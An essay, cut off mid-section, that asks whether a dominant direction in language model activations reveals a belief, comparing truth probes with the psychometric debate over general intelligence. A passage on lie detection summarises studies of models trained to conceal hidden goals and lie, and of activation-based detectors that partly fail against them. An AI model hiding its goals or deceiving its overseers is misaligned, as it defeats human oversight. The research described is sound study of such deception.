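# Does a dominant direction in a model's activations reveal a belief or a statistical artifact?

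## Directions in activations and the inference from dominance to belief

A large language model predicts how a text continues by computing many thousands of intermediate numbers. When researchers treat these numbers as coordinates, true and false statements often fall into separate groups. Some researchers treat the line from one group to the other as a readout of what the model takes to be true. Others suspect that the line reflects the particular statements chosen, or some other property that correlates with truth in those statements. Psychologists have had a similar dispute since 1904 over whether general intelligence, a quantity they calculate from the correlations among test scores, is a real variable.

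### Activations, layers and projections

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and passes them through a series of processing stages called layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. Recording one activation for each of a thousand sentences gives a thousand points in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

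Most studies of truth record the activation at the last token, where the model has processed the whole sentence, because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, adds a full stop after the final word and records the activation there. Without the full stop, the last token would be "star" in "The Sun is a star" and "planet" in "The Sun is a planet", so the two activations would differ partly because the words differ.

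A direction is a line through activation space, written as a list w that has as many numbers as the activation and is scaled to length one. The projection of an activation h onto w, w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …, gives the statement's position along the line as a single number. Researchers usually centre the activations first by subtracting the average of the whole set, which puts the average statement at zero. A direction can run along one of the 4,096 coordinates, but most directions mix many of them, and Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, look for a truth direction among these mixtures.

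### Three ways to find a direction

The dominant direction of a set of activations is the one with the most variance, which usually means the first principal component. This is the unit vector w that maximises the variance of w·h over the centred activations h. That variance equals wᵀCw, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. *Principal Components Analysis*, a chapter of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, derives the equation Cw = λw by maximising wᵀCw while holding the length of w at one. The solutions are the eigenvectors of C, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its eigenvector, so the first principal component is the eigenvector with the largest λ. Its share of the total variance is that λ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

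The calculation does not use the truth or falsehood of any statement. It also does not determine the sign of the direction, since activations have the same variance along w and −w. In practice, researchers tend to use labels before and after the calculation. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a common method of taking pairs of inputs that differ in the property of interest, computing the first principal component of the differences between their activations, and choosing which end counts as positive by a majority of labelled examples. Writing the pairs also requires knowing which answer is right.

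The difference of means needs labels. Its direction is that of μ⁺ − μ⁻, the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones. A linear probe also needs labels, but it learns its direction, w, through training. In the version that Poulis and colleagues use, the probe gives the probability that a statement is true as σ(w·h), where h is the statement's centred activation and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The difference of means depends only on the two averages. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe draws on every training example and can find a better separation when the averages are a poor guide.

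Four invented activations, each a pair of numbers, are enough to show how the methods differ. Two are for statements about cities and two are for statements about Spanish words. Every true statement gets the contribution (1, 1) and every false one gets (−1, −1). Statements about cities also get (3, 0), and statements about words get (−3, 0). Truth lies along the diagonal by construction, so we know the right answer in advance.

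| Statement | Activation | Position on first principal component (0.99, 0.11) | Position on difference of means (0.71, 0.71) | Position on probe direction (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (4, 1) | 4.09 | 3.54 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (2, −1) | 1.88 | 0.71 | −1 |
| "Nariz" means "nose" (true) | (−2, 1) | −1.88 | −0.71 | 1 |
| "Nariz" means "giraffe" (false) | (−4, −1) | −4.09 | −3.54 | −1 |

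The four points average to zero. Their first coordinate has variance 10, their second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The larger eigenvalue is about 10.11 out of a total variance of 11, so the first principal component explains 92 per cent of the variance. This component is nearly parallel to the horizontal axis and separates cities from words. It is useless for telling true from false, because there is one true and one false statement on each side of zero.

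The difference of means is (2, 2), which lies on the diagonal. A cut at zero along the diagonal gets only two of the four statements right, because a statement's topic also shifts it along that line. If trained long enough, the probe settles on the direction with the widest gap between the two classes, which here is the vertical. The vertical sorts all four statements correctly but lies 45 degrees away from the truth direction used in the construction. Marks and Tegmark make the general point that logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to avoid interference when a second property varies independently of truth and its direction is not perpendicular to truth's. A probe can therefore be highly accurate without having found the direction of the feature itself.

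If the topic's contribution shrinks from 3 to 0.5, as if the researcher had picked statements on closely related subjects, the activations become (1.5, 1), (−0.5, −1), (0.5, 1) and (−1.5, −1). The first principal component becomes (0.75, 0.66), close to the diagonal, and sorts all four statements by truth. It explains 95 per cent of the variance, only slightly more than the component that sorted by topic. Truth contributes the same amount in both versions, so the change in the spread of topics alone determined which property the dominant direction followed.

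Truth is seldom the largest source of variation in real activations. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues measured the variance along a trained probe's truth direction and along the highest-variance direction perpendicular to it, for nine sets of statements. On average, the truth direction accounted for 7.5 per cent of the variance and the perpendicular direction for 26.9 per cent. The figures were 17.0 and 29.3 per cent for plain statements that a city is in a country, and 1.1 and 42.6 per cent for statements that count how many of five cities are in a given country. The truth direction had the larger share in two of the nine sets, one of negated city statements and one of city statements joined in pairs by "and". These shares are a rough guide to how much truth contributes, because a probe's direction may tilt away from high-variance features, as it does in the toy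 set, but they still make it unsafe to assume that a truth direction is dominant.

### From a dominant direction to a belief

Suppose, though, that the dominant direction in a set of activations does separate true statements from false ones. The argument that this direction shows what the model believes then has four premises.

1. One direction has the most variance among the activations for a set of statements.
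2. Position on that direction sorts the true statements from the false ones.
3. The best explanation of the sorting is a single internal variable for truth.
4. The model relies on that variable when it computes its outputs.

Conclusion: the direction reveals what the model believes.

Premises 1 and 2 are measurements that anyone with access to the activations can check. Premise 3 infers a single variable as the best explanation of those measurements, so its strength depends on which other explanations the researcher has ruled out. Premise 4 is a causal claim, and establishing it requires changing the activation and observing whether the output changes. A plot or an accuracy figure is not enough. Even if the model relies on the variable, whether it counts as a belief depends on what one requires of a belief.

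A direction that separates outcomes accurately is also weaker evidence of belief than it looks. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting instructions, argues that we should expect to find an accurate linear direction, because a model that produces two different outcomes must encode the difference somewhere. Its best probe predicted the outcome with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.97. A classifier given only surface facts about each prompt, such as the type of constraint, already reached 0.80, so the probe should be judged by its 17-point gain over that baseline rather than its 47-point gain over chance.

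Researchers nevertheless use the inference. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) trains a logistic probe on prompts that ask whether a claim is correct and calls the result a truth direction. It treats this direction as the model's internal belief and compares the model's written explanations with it. *Social Priors* (2026) fits a truth direction on Qwen3-32B, then uses it unchanged to infer which claims retrained copies of the model have come to accept. In both cases the direction comes from labelled statements, so the argument starts at premise 2 and doesn't depend on dominance.

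In *The Assistant Axis*, a study of personas rather than truth, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did start from a dominant direction. They had three models play 275 characters, averaged the activations for each character, and computed the principal components of the averages. The first component ran from ghosts, bards and tricksters at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other, with the models' ordinary assistant persona near the reviewers and consultants. They then computed the difference of means between the default persona and the characters, and found that it pointed in a similar direction (a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model, where 1 means identical). Pushing activations along this difference of means changed how readily the models took on other identities. They still recommend the difference of means for new models, since the first component may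 not have the same meaning there. A dominant direction can therefore correspond to a variable the model uses, but in this case most of the evidence came from the intervention.

### Weaker conclusions from the same evidence

A direction can satisfy the first two premises and still only summarize the dataset. *Factor Analysis* (2010), another set of Carnegie Mellon lecture notes, describes principal component analysis as algebra that supports no inference beyond the data in hand. The chapter on principal components gives an example from genetics. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and collaborators mapped gene frequencies across the Old World, computed principal components, and interpreted the leading ones as traces of ancient migrations, such as the spread of farming from the Fertile Crescent. John Novembre and Matthew Stephens later simulated populations in which genes diffused between neighbours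 without any migration, and obtained very similar maps. The components are therefore poor evidence for the migrations, though the migrations may have happened.

The direction may instead track a rival feature, something real inside the model other than truth. Vicidomini found an example in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. When the set contained only affirmative sentences, the dominant direction of differences between their true and false versions separated true from false well. Once the set also contained negated sentences, the dominant direction lined up almost perfectly with polarity, the difference between affirmative and negated wording (cosine 0.96), and only weakly with a general direction for truth (0.16). *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a rival that would have been hard to predict. Its experiments altered prompts in several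 ways, each meant to induce a different internal state. In every model, one component explained at least 68 per cent of the variance among the resulting difference vectors, and that component reflected only that someone had modified the prompt.

A model may also compute a truth signal without using it. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) examines prompts whose evidence about cause and effect contradicts common sense. The activations match the answer that the evidence supports, but the model's "Yes" or "No" reply often does not. The direction that carries the right answer is stable and outperforms random directions in control tests, but it is not a switch that flips the reply. Such a signal meets premise 3 but fails premise 4. An engineer could still find it useful, but it would be odd to call it the model's belief if the model's answers don't depend on it.

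### What depends on the answer

Whether a direction reveals a belief matters in practice for telling a model's lies from its errors, since a false sentence alone does not show which it is. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes to be false, so any detector of knowing falsehoods depends on some way of establishing what the model believes.

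How much it matters whether a direction represents belief or only correlates with it depends on what the detector is used for. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among several and can be useful even if it picks up a feature that merely correlates with lying. Under the strong hope, a detector supports confident claims about belief, such as a probability of at least 95 per cent that a model does not think it has a certain hidden goal. Such claims require the argument's full conclusion, that the direction represents belief. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on models they had trained to conceal something, after checking that the concealed belief appeared in the models' written reasoning. Detectors that relied on activations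 or output probabilities had reached a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told the original models to lie. On the models trained to lie, they fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is guessing.

Four months later Hollinsworth and colleagues did much better in a similar setting. They used two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, though only one is lying. After they removed the reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure, their detector ranked a lying case above an honest one 99.5 per cent of the time. Activations can therefore separate a lie from an honest denial even when their wording does not distinguish them. But the detector was a small neural network that combined six layers and many tokens, so the result does not show whether any single direction would have been enough.

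## The psychometric dispute over whether general intelligence is a real variable

The dispute began with the English psychologist Charles Spearman, who observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this pattern to a single quantity that he called general intelligence, or g. Both sides accept that test scores correlate, but they disagree about whether g causes the scores or only summarises them.

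### Spearman's one-factor model

In *General Intelligence* (1904), Spearman compared how finely people could discriminate with three of their senses with three judges' grades of their intelligence. All nine correlations were positive. The smallest was 0.25 and the average was 0.38, or 0.54 after he corrected for measurement error. He took such a correlation to show that the two series have "something common". For example, two people's fortunes rise and fall together if both hold shares in the same stock. He treated the psychological nature of the common element as a separate question and left it for later.

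*Factor Analysis* states his model in modern notation. Let Xᵢ be a person's score on test i, rescaled so that the scores average zero and have a variance of one. Then

Xᵢ = wᵢG + eᵢ

where G is the person's general intelligence, also with mean zero and variance one, wᵢ is the loading of test i, and eᵢ is everything specific to that test, including measurement error. The model assumes that the specific parts do not correlate with G or with one another.

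The covariance v_ij between tests i and j is the average of XᵢXⱼ, which equals their correlation because the scores have unit variance. Multiplying out gives wᵢwⱼG² plus terms that contain eᵢ or eⱼ. Those terms average to zero and G² averages to one, so v_ij = wᵢwⱼ. For any four tests i, j, k and l, it follows that

v_ij · v_kl = wᵢwⱼwₖwₗ = v_il · v_kj

This is the tetrad equation. If four tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.72 and tests 3 and 4 at 0.42, and the product is 0.3024. Tests 1 and 4 correlate at 0.54 and tests 2 and 3 at 0.56, and the product is again 0.3024. Real data can break the equation. If tests 3 and 4 both involve arithmetic, and skill at arithmetic raises their correlation to 0.60, the first product becomes 0.432 while the second stays at 0.3024.

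Spearman found that the equation held approximately for school grades and concluded that a general factor must exist. *Factor Analysis* calls this a logical fallacy, because the equation follows from the one-factor model but may also follow from others. Spearman's model then failed when results from larger and more varied batteries of tests violated the tetrad equations by more than sampling error could explain. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone responded with models that have several factors. In later work, g is usually the leading factor among several, or a higher-order factor that accounts for the correlations among narrower ones.

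### Components and factors

Researchers have used the name g for two different quantities, a component and a factor. A component is a weighted sum of the test scores, just as a statement's position on a direction is a weighted sum of its coordinates. Anyone who has the scores can calculate it. A factor is a supposed cause of the scores, and in the factor model each score is a weighted sum of factors plus noise. This model is a hypothesis about where the scores came from, so data can provide evidence against it.

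Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, uses cars to show that a component can describe data well without being a cause. From ten attributes of car models, such as price, weight and horsepower, he calculated two components that together describe 83 per cent of the variance. The first rises with every attribute except fuel economy, so it amounts to a car's size relative to the average. An engineer cannot increase a car's horsepower by adjusting its position on this component. If the two components were causes of the kind Spearman had in mind, fuel economy and horsepower would no longer correlate once we held both components fixed, but the data clearly show that they still do.

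A factor is also harder to measure than a component. Even if we repeated each of k tests until the measurement error averaged out, we would have k scores but k + 1 unknowns: the general factor and the specific part of each test. If a person scored above average on every test, we couldn't tell whether they had high general ability, or average general ability and high specific abilities. Shalizi himself doesn't think this objection is decisive, because a cause that we can't measure precisely may still be real.

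### What positive correlations guarantee

After larger batteries had refuted the one-factor model, defenders of g pointed to how much of the correlations among tests the leading factor accounted for. But positive correlations produce a large first component or factor by arithmetic alone. Suppose that p tests all correlate with one another at r. Their correlation matrix has ones on the diagonal and r everywhere else, so every row adds up to 1 + (p − 1)r. Multiplying the matrix by a list of p ones returns the same list multiplied by that sum. Equal weights are therefore an eigenvector, with eigenvalue 1 + (p − 1)r. Any set of weights that adds up to zero is also an eigenvector, with the smaller eigenvalue 1 − r. The total variance is p, so the first component's share is

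[1 + (p − 1)r] / p

If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.3, the first principal component has an eigenvalue of 3.7, or 37 per cent of the variance, and each of the other nine has 7 per cent. This result doesn't depend on why the tests correlate, and a large first component doesn't require equal correlations. If p tests have an average correlation of r̄, the equally weighted sum of their standardised scores, with the weights scaled to unit length, has variance 1 + (p − 1)r̄. The first component has at least that much, because it has the largest variance of any sum with unit-length weights. Shalizi adds that, by the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a matrix whose entries are all positive has a single largest eigenvalue, and every weight in its eigenvector is positive. So whenever all the tests correlate positively, the dominant component rises with every test score.

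A one-factor model of the same ten tests reproduces their correlations with loadings of √0.3, about 0.55, so the factor accounts for 30 per cent of the variance. The first principal component accounts for 37 per cent because it also includes some of the variance specific to each test. If the correlations all fell to zero, the factor would account for nothing, but every component would still account for 10 per cent. For reasons like these, *On Common Factor and Principal Component Representations of Data* argues that researchers should never use principal components to find latent structure and should use factor analysis instead. Following that advice avoids one source of error, but a good fit still does not show that the factor causes the test scores.

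The share of variance that a factor describes is very weak evidence for a common cause, as Shalizi shows with random numbers. He drew the ten correlations among five imaginary tests at random between 0 and 1, generated scores with those correlations for 1,000 imaginary people, and found the single factor that fitted best. It described 55.9 per cent of the variance. Over a thousand repetitions with new correlations, the average was 47.1 per cent, and it was still 28.9 per cent when he kept the correlations below 0.5. He puts the usual figure for g in real test batteries at around a third. A goodness-of-fit test is more demanding, and it overwhelmingly rejected the one-factor model in his first example.

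### Gould's charge of reification

The best-known critic of g was the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), he accused Spearman and his successors of reification, for computing an axis from a table of correlations and then treating it as a thing with a location in the brain and a definite degree of heritability. Carroll (1995), in a hostile review also titled *The Mismeasure of Man*, quotes Gould's main arguments. One is that researchers can rotate the axes until the general factor disappears without losing any information. Another is that g is consistent with two opposite explanations, since some people may do well on most tests because they inherited more mental ability or because they had good schools, enough to eat and books at home.

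Gould's second argument does not show that g lacks a cause, because a good upbringing would be a real common cause of test scores, even though it is not an ability. Shalizi describes a case in which it would be easy to mistake such a cause for an ability. In his example, verbal, spatial and problem-solving skills depend on separate parts of the brain and separate genes, and practising one does not improve the others. Nutrition, illness and stress could still affect all three. A factor analysis would then produce a general factor that reflected something like the quality of a child's environment. In the terms used for activations, that factor would be a rival feature.

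### One factor from 2,766 independent abilities

Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, attacked Spearman's inference more directly. In his model, first published in 1916, the mind has a very large number of small, independent abilities, and each test draws on a sample of them. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap, so the correlation does not require a general ability.

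*Factor Analysis* shows why this arrangement looks like a single factor. If the pool contains N abilities of equal variance, and test i uses each of them with probability zᵢ, independently of the other tests, then tests i and j share Nzᵢzⱼ abilities on average. Their covariance is proportional to the number of abilities they share, so the average covariance is a product of one number for test i and one for test j. Spearman's model has the same form, so the tetrad equation holds on average. When the pool is large, the actual overlaps are close to their averages, and almost any random assignment of abilities to tests comes close to satisfying the equation.

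Shalizi simulated a version with 11 tests, the number in a widely used Wechsler intelligence scale. Each test depended on between 1 and 500 abilities from a common pool of 500, plus between 1 and 500 of its own. There were 2,766 abilities in all, and only 3 of them entered all 11 tests. He gave each of 1,000 simulated people an independent random value for every ability, then calculated each test score by adding the relevant values and a little noise. A standard factor analysis found one factor that described 47.8 per cent of the variance. Every test had a positive loading on it, from 0.416 to 0.955. The test of fit, which had rejected the random correlations, gave a p-value of 0.709, so it gave no reason to add a second factor.

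The loadings follow from how much the tests' abilities overlap. Test 1 used 478 abilities from the pool and 28 of its own, while test 6 used 405 and 26. On average, two such tests share 478 × 405 / 500, or about 387 abilities, which implies a correlation of 0.83, close to the product of their loadings, 0.82. Tests 4 and 5 used only 154 and 229 abilities from the pool, which implies a correlation of 0.17, and the product of their loadings is 0.19. A high loading in this simulation means only that a test uses much of the pool and relatively little else.

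The 47.8 per cent was high by chance. When Shalizi reassigned the abilities a thousand times, the factor described 29 per cent of the variance on average, which is not far from his figure for real tests. The good fit, however, recurred in repeated simulations for *Factor Analysis*, where the p-values were about as evenly spread as they would be if a single factor had generated the scores. The fit test therefore has little or no power to distinguish Thomson's model from Spearman's.

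Shalizi does not offer the model as a serious account of thinking, and he concedes that it makes g look too strong, since real intelligence tests fail the one-factor test that the simulated ones pass. Several separate pools of abilities would produce several factors, which is closer to what psychologists find. In a notebook page, *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), he suggests that the two accounts might differ in the expected scores they allow, rather than in correlations. A model with fewer factors than tests confines people's expected scores to a flat surface with as many dimensions as factors, while a large pool of abilities seems to impose no such limit. He leaves open whether researchers could use this difference in practice, because noise scatters the observed scores in both models.

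### Correlations from abilities that help one another

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) lists three findings, raised by earlier critics, that are hard to explain with Thomson's model. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although the model predicts high loadings for tests that use many abilities. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem to need much the same abilities but correlate only modestly, while some tests with little in common correlate strongly. Brain damage can destroy one skill and spare others that normally go with it.

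Van der Maas and colleagues propose a different explanation, called mutualism, in which mental abilities may support one another as a child develops. Better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, and better strategies make short-term memory more efficient. In their analogy, ecologists who found that clean lakes also had more fish and more kinds of plants might extract a general factor of lake quality. They need not suppose that this factor caused the rest, because the species and the water could support one another.

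The model borrows an equation from population biology. The level xᵢ of each mental process changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other processes. The first term makes the process grow at a speed set by aᵢ and level off at Kᵢ, the limit that its own resources impose. The second adds the help that it gets from the others, with Mᵢⱼ as the strength of the help that process j gives to process i. Both aᵢ and Kᵢ differ from person to person and may be entirely independent across processes.

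The effect appears even with two processes. If each strengthens the other by 0.2 times its own level, growth stops when x₁ = K₁ + 0.2x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + 0.2x₁, which gives x₁ = (K₁ + 0.2K₂)/0.96 and x₂ = (K₂ + 0.2K₁)/0.96. Each final level depends on both limits. If K₁ and K₂ are independent and vary equally across people, x₁ and x₂ correlate at 0.4/1.04, or about 0.38. When many processes reinforce one another, all the correlations can become positive, and a general factor follows by the arithmetic above.

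In such a model, raising a person's g only means raising one or more of the processes. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom, 2014) concludes that if mutualism is correct, g is an index with no causal role, and that looking for it in the brain or the genes is useless.

### The defence of g

Carroll, an American psychologist who worked on factor analysis for most of his career, rejects the charge of reification. He argues that factors are sources of variance and that a noun like g is a convenience, like "gravity" and "mass" in physics. He treats the claim that a factor causes anything as a hypothesis, which later work must confirm or refute. Spearman made a similar point in 1904, calling "thingness" a crutch for popular thought that has no place in strict science. Carroll's reply shows that careful factor analysts are not naive about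 reification, but he also concedes that the causal claim needs evidence from outside the factor analysis.

Carroll also argues that factor analysis can recover a general factor from correlations generated by a structure that contains one, so finding a general factor in real data gives some reason to believe that one exists. But Thomson's model shows that factor analysis also produces a general factor when there is none, so finding one does not show which case holds. Carroll himself warns that the nature of g depends on the tests. A mostly verbal battery gives a g that leans towards verbal ability. Psychologists still debate whether g is a single trait or a composite.

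In *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, Dalliard disputes Shalizi's suggestion that tests correlate because psychologists design them to. The 1989 revision of the Woodcock-Johnson battery rested on the view that g is a statistical artifact, yet its 29 tests all correlate positively, and a general factor accounts for 59 per cent of their shared variance. In a Minnesota study of twins and their families, people took 42 tests from three batteries with different theoretical backgrounds, and all 861 correlations were positive. These examples count heavily against Shalizi on this point, but they do not affect the arithmetic, because positive correlations produce a large first component whether or not anyone planned them.

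Dalliard also reports that Wendy Johnson and colleagues calculated a g from each of the three Minnesota batteries, could not distinguish the three statistically, and later replicated the result in another sample. He takes this as evidence against Thomson's model because he thinks that, under the model, each battery should have its own g. That is true if the batteries draw on different pools of abilities. But if every test samples at random from the same pool, the covariance of any two tests is proportional to zᵢzⱼ whichever batteries they belong to, so the tetrad equation holds across batteries as well as within them. Agreement between batteries therefore shows that g does not depend on one choice of tests, but not that g is a single cause.

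The ability of g to predict outcomes is stronger evidence that it matters. In a large British study that Dalliard cites, g at age 11 explained 59 per cent of the differences in mathematics examination results about five years later, and 18 per cent of those in art and design. Once the researchers accounted for g, verbal ability explained only another 2.2 per cent on average. But a sum can predict an outcome without being a single cause, as long as its parts matter for the outcome. Shalizi imagines a score that combines intelligence tests with physical fitness and good looks, which nobody would take for one variable. He guesses that it would predict success in life even better than IQ does.

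Dalliard replies that a composite can still be real in the sense that matters. Height is the sum of the lengths of many bones, yet people differ in height and natural selection can act on it. Sampling would then explain what g consists of without refuting it. This is a reasonable defence of g as a dimension along which people differ, but that claim is weaker than Spearman's and is compatible with both Thomson's model and mutualism.

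Tredoux (2025) argues in a commentary that Thomson had only restated Spearman's theory. Thomson explained test scores by many small abilities, which he called bonds. Suppose that tests k and j use fractions pₖ and pⱼ of N equal bonds, and ignore everything else that affects the scores. The expected overlap is pₖpⱼN bonds. Dividing this by the square root of the product of the tests' variances, pₖN and pⱼN, gives a correlation of √(pₖpⱼ). This is Spearman's formula, with √pₖ and √pⱼ as the loadings. Tredoux adds that any bond can contribute to any test, so each one is already a small piece of general ability (g). Tredoux concludes that Thomson assumed g while claiming he could do without it.

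The algebra is correct, but if both theories imply the same correlations, those correlations cannot be evidence for Spearman's one common cause over Thomson's many, or the reverse. The theories still differ in that a change in Spearman's G would shift a person's scores on all the tests at once, while a change in one of Thomson's bonds would slightly shift the scores on the tests that use it. Tredoux has a stronger argument in asking how a mind would pick out the right bonds for a problem and combine their work, which Thomson never explained. Thomson protested in 1949 that he meant much more than that g is composite. He thought the causes behind the factors were an "inextricable tangle".

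Evidence about what happens when one part of the mind changes would help separate the theories. The American psychologist Arthur Jensen, whom Dalliard quotes, compared g to a battery that drives two motors. Both motors slow down as the battery runs low, but breaking one does not affect the other. If the motors shared parts, as Thomson's tests share abilities, damage to one should often impair the other. Jensen therefore counted cases of brain damage that ruin a single skill as evidence against sampling. Shalizi uses the same kind of evidence for the opposite purpose, because studies of brain damage have revealed many specific links among abilities that factor analysis never predicted. Psychologists have to wait for such injuries to occur, and an injury seldom changes only one thing.

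### From test scores to activations

We can apply the dispute to language models by treating each statement as a person and each coordinate of the activation as a test.

| Mental testing | Activations | How close the parallel is |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Statement | Close: each supplies one list of numbers |
| Test | Coordinate of the activation | Partial: psychologists design tests, while coordinates come out of training |
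| Score on a test | Value of a coordinate | Partial: a higher score means a better performance, but the sign of a coordinate is arbitrary |
| Choice of people to test | Choice of statements | Close: either choice can change the correlations |
| First component of the scores | Dominant direction | Close: the same calculation, though psychologists usually rescale the scores first |
| g as the cause of the scores | Belief variable | Close: both go beyond the calculation |
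| Many small abilities that tests share | Many features that coordinates share | Close: both could produce a strong component without a single cause |
| School grades and job performance | Labels of true and false | Close: a composite or a rival can match either |
| Brain damage | Intervention on an activation | Partial: researchers can change activations far more precisely |

The correlation between two tests can depend heavily on who takes them. In Shalizi's first random example, tests 1 and 5 correlated at 0.241 across all 1,000 imaginary people. Among those who scored above 120 on test 1, where the average was 100, the correlation was 0.017. A researcher who studies activations usually writes or selects every statement, which gives them much more control over the correlations than a psychologist who tests whoever is available.

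The mathematical guarantee does not carry over to a model's activations. Mental tests are all scored so that higher means better, which makes it possible for every correlation to be positive. Neither direction along an activation coordinate counts as better. In a model such as Llama, we could reverse the sign of one coordinate throughout, change the signs of the weights that write to it and read from it, and get exactly the same outputs. Reversing signs will not generally make all the correlations positive. If coordinate A correlates positively with B and C, while B and C correlate negatively with each other, at least one negative correlation remains whichever signs we reverse.

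When correlations have mixed signs, some direction must still have the most variance, but its share is not guaranteed to be large. It can be, though. When Shalizi let the correlations among his five imaginary tests range from −1 to 1, the best single factor still described 40 per cent of the variance on average. We can infer little from five variables about an activation with 4,096. The size of the first component in activations therefore needs an explanation, which may lie in the model or in the choice of statements.

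The problem of inferring a cause from a statistical summary does carry over to model activations. A dominant direction that separates true statements from false ones could come from a single internal variable for truth, a rival feature, or many smaller features that happen to vary together across the chosen statements. Spearman faced a similar problem with his tetrads. He had found the pattern that one common cause would produce, but he had not ruled out other arrangements that also produce it.

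## Why the data do not fix the axes

Spearman and Thomson disagreed about whether a common factor existed. Even if they had agreed that a few factors produced the scores, they could not have identified those factors from the correlations. With two or more factors, many sets of axes fit the same correlations equally well, and each set describes different factors. This problem, called rotation indeterminacy, also arises in language models when true and false statements differ along two directions. One pair of axes may include a direction for truth while another pair that fits just as well does not.

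### Rotation leaves the fit unchanged

Let X be a table of test scores with one row per person and one column per test. The factor model is

X = Fw + ε

where F holds each person's scores on the factors, w holds the loadings, and ε is noise. *Factor Analysis* derives the problem by inserting an orthogonal matrix o, such as a rotation, together with its transpose oᵀ. By definition ooᵀ = I, the identity matrix, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged. So

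X = Fw + ε = F(ooᵀ)w + ε = (Fo)(oᵀw) + ε

The new factors Fo, with the new loadings oᵀw, reproduce every score exactly. They also meet the model's assumptions, because each still has a variance of one and they remain uncorrelated. The correlations that the model implies depend on the loadings only through wᵀw, and (oᵀw)ᵀ(oᵀw) equals wᵀw. If the factors and the noise are Gaussian (normally distributed), the probability of the data also depends on the loadings only through wᵀw, so testing more people does not help to choose between the two sets of loadings. With a single factor, o can only be 1 or −1, so only the sign is undetermined.

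The table gives two sets of loadings for four invented tests. Rotating one set by 45 degrees produces the other.

| Test | General ability | Words over numbers | Verbal ability | Mathematical ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Reading | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Algebra | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Geometry | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

In the first version, everyone draws on a general ability, and people also lean towards words or towards numbers. In the second, there are two separate abilities, one for words and one for numbers, and each helps a little with the other kind of test. Every correlation is the same in both versions, 0.52 between two tests of the same kind and 0.20 between two tests of different kinds. The versions make different predictions about what would happen if training improved one of the factors.

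Principal component analysis chooses axes by a rule that is a convention for describing data. The first component is the direction with the most variance, and each later one has the most variance among directions perpendicular to those before it. For these four tests the rule selects the first version, with 48 per cent of the variance on the general component and 28 per cent on the contrast between words and numbers. The answer is unique as long as no two components have equal variance, but real causes need not be perpendicular or lie along the directions of greatest variance.

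### Simple structure and Gould's argument

In the 1930s Thurstone proposed a different rule, which he called simple structure. The researcher rotates the axes until each test has loadings close to zero on most factors and high loadings on only a few. The rule makes sense if a typical ability matters for some tasks and not for others. Thurstone also allowed axes that were not at right angles, so that factors could correlate. In one example he rotated the factors of fifteen psychological tests and arrived at three correlated "primary traits".

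Varimax, a later and widely used rule of the same kind, picks the rotation that maximises the variance of the squared loadings within each factor. In the table, the squared loadings on general ability are all 0.36 and those on the contrast are all 0.16, so the variance within each factor is zero. The squared loadings on verbal ability, like those on mathematical ability, are 0.50 for two tests and 0.02 for the other two. Varimax therefore selects the verbal and mathematical factors, and would do so even if a general ability had produced the scores.

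Gould was right that rotation can make g disappear, so the good fit of a general factor is no reason to think g exists. But his argument counts equally against Thurstone's primary traits, because the opposite rotation removes them and restores g.

The general factor can also return if we tilt the axes until one runs exactly through the two verbal tests and the other through the two mathematical ones. Each test then has a loading of 0.72 on its own factor and zero on the other, which is perfect simple structure. But the two factors now correlate at 0.38, and a researcher who wants to explain that correlation may propose a general factor, g, above them. Rotation doesn't change the positive correlations between the tests, which g was supposed to explain.

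### When the shape of the data picks the axes

The argument so far uses only correlations, which discard most of the information about how scores are distributed. If two independent factors are Gaussian and have equal variance, a plot of people's scores on them is a round cloud that looks the same however it is rotated. Other distributions produce clouds with corners or arms, which can reveal the axes.

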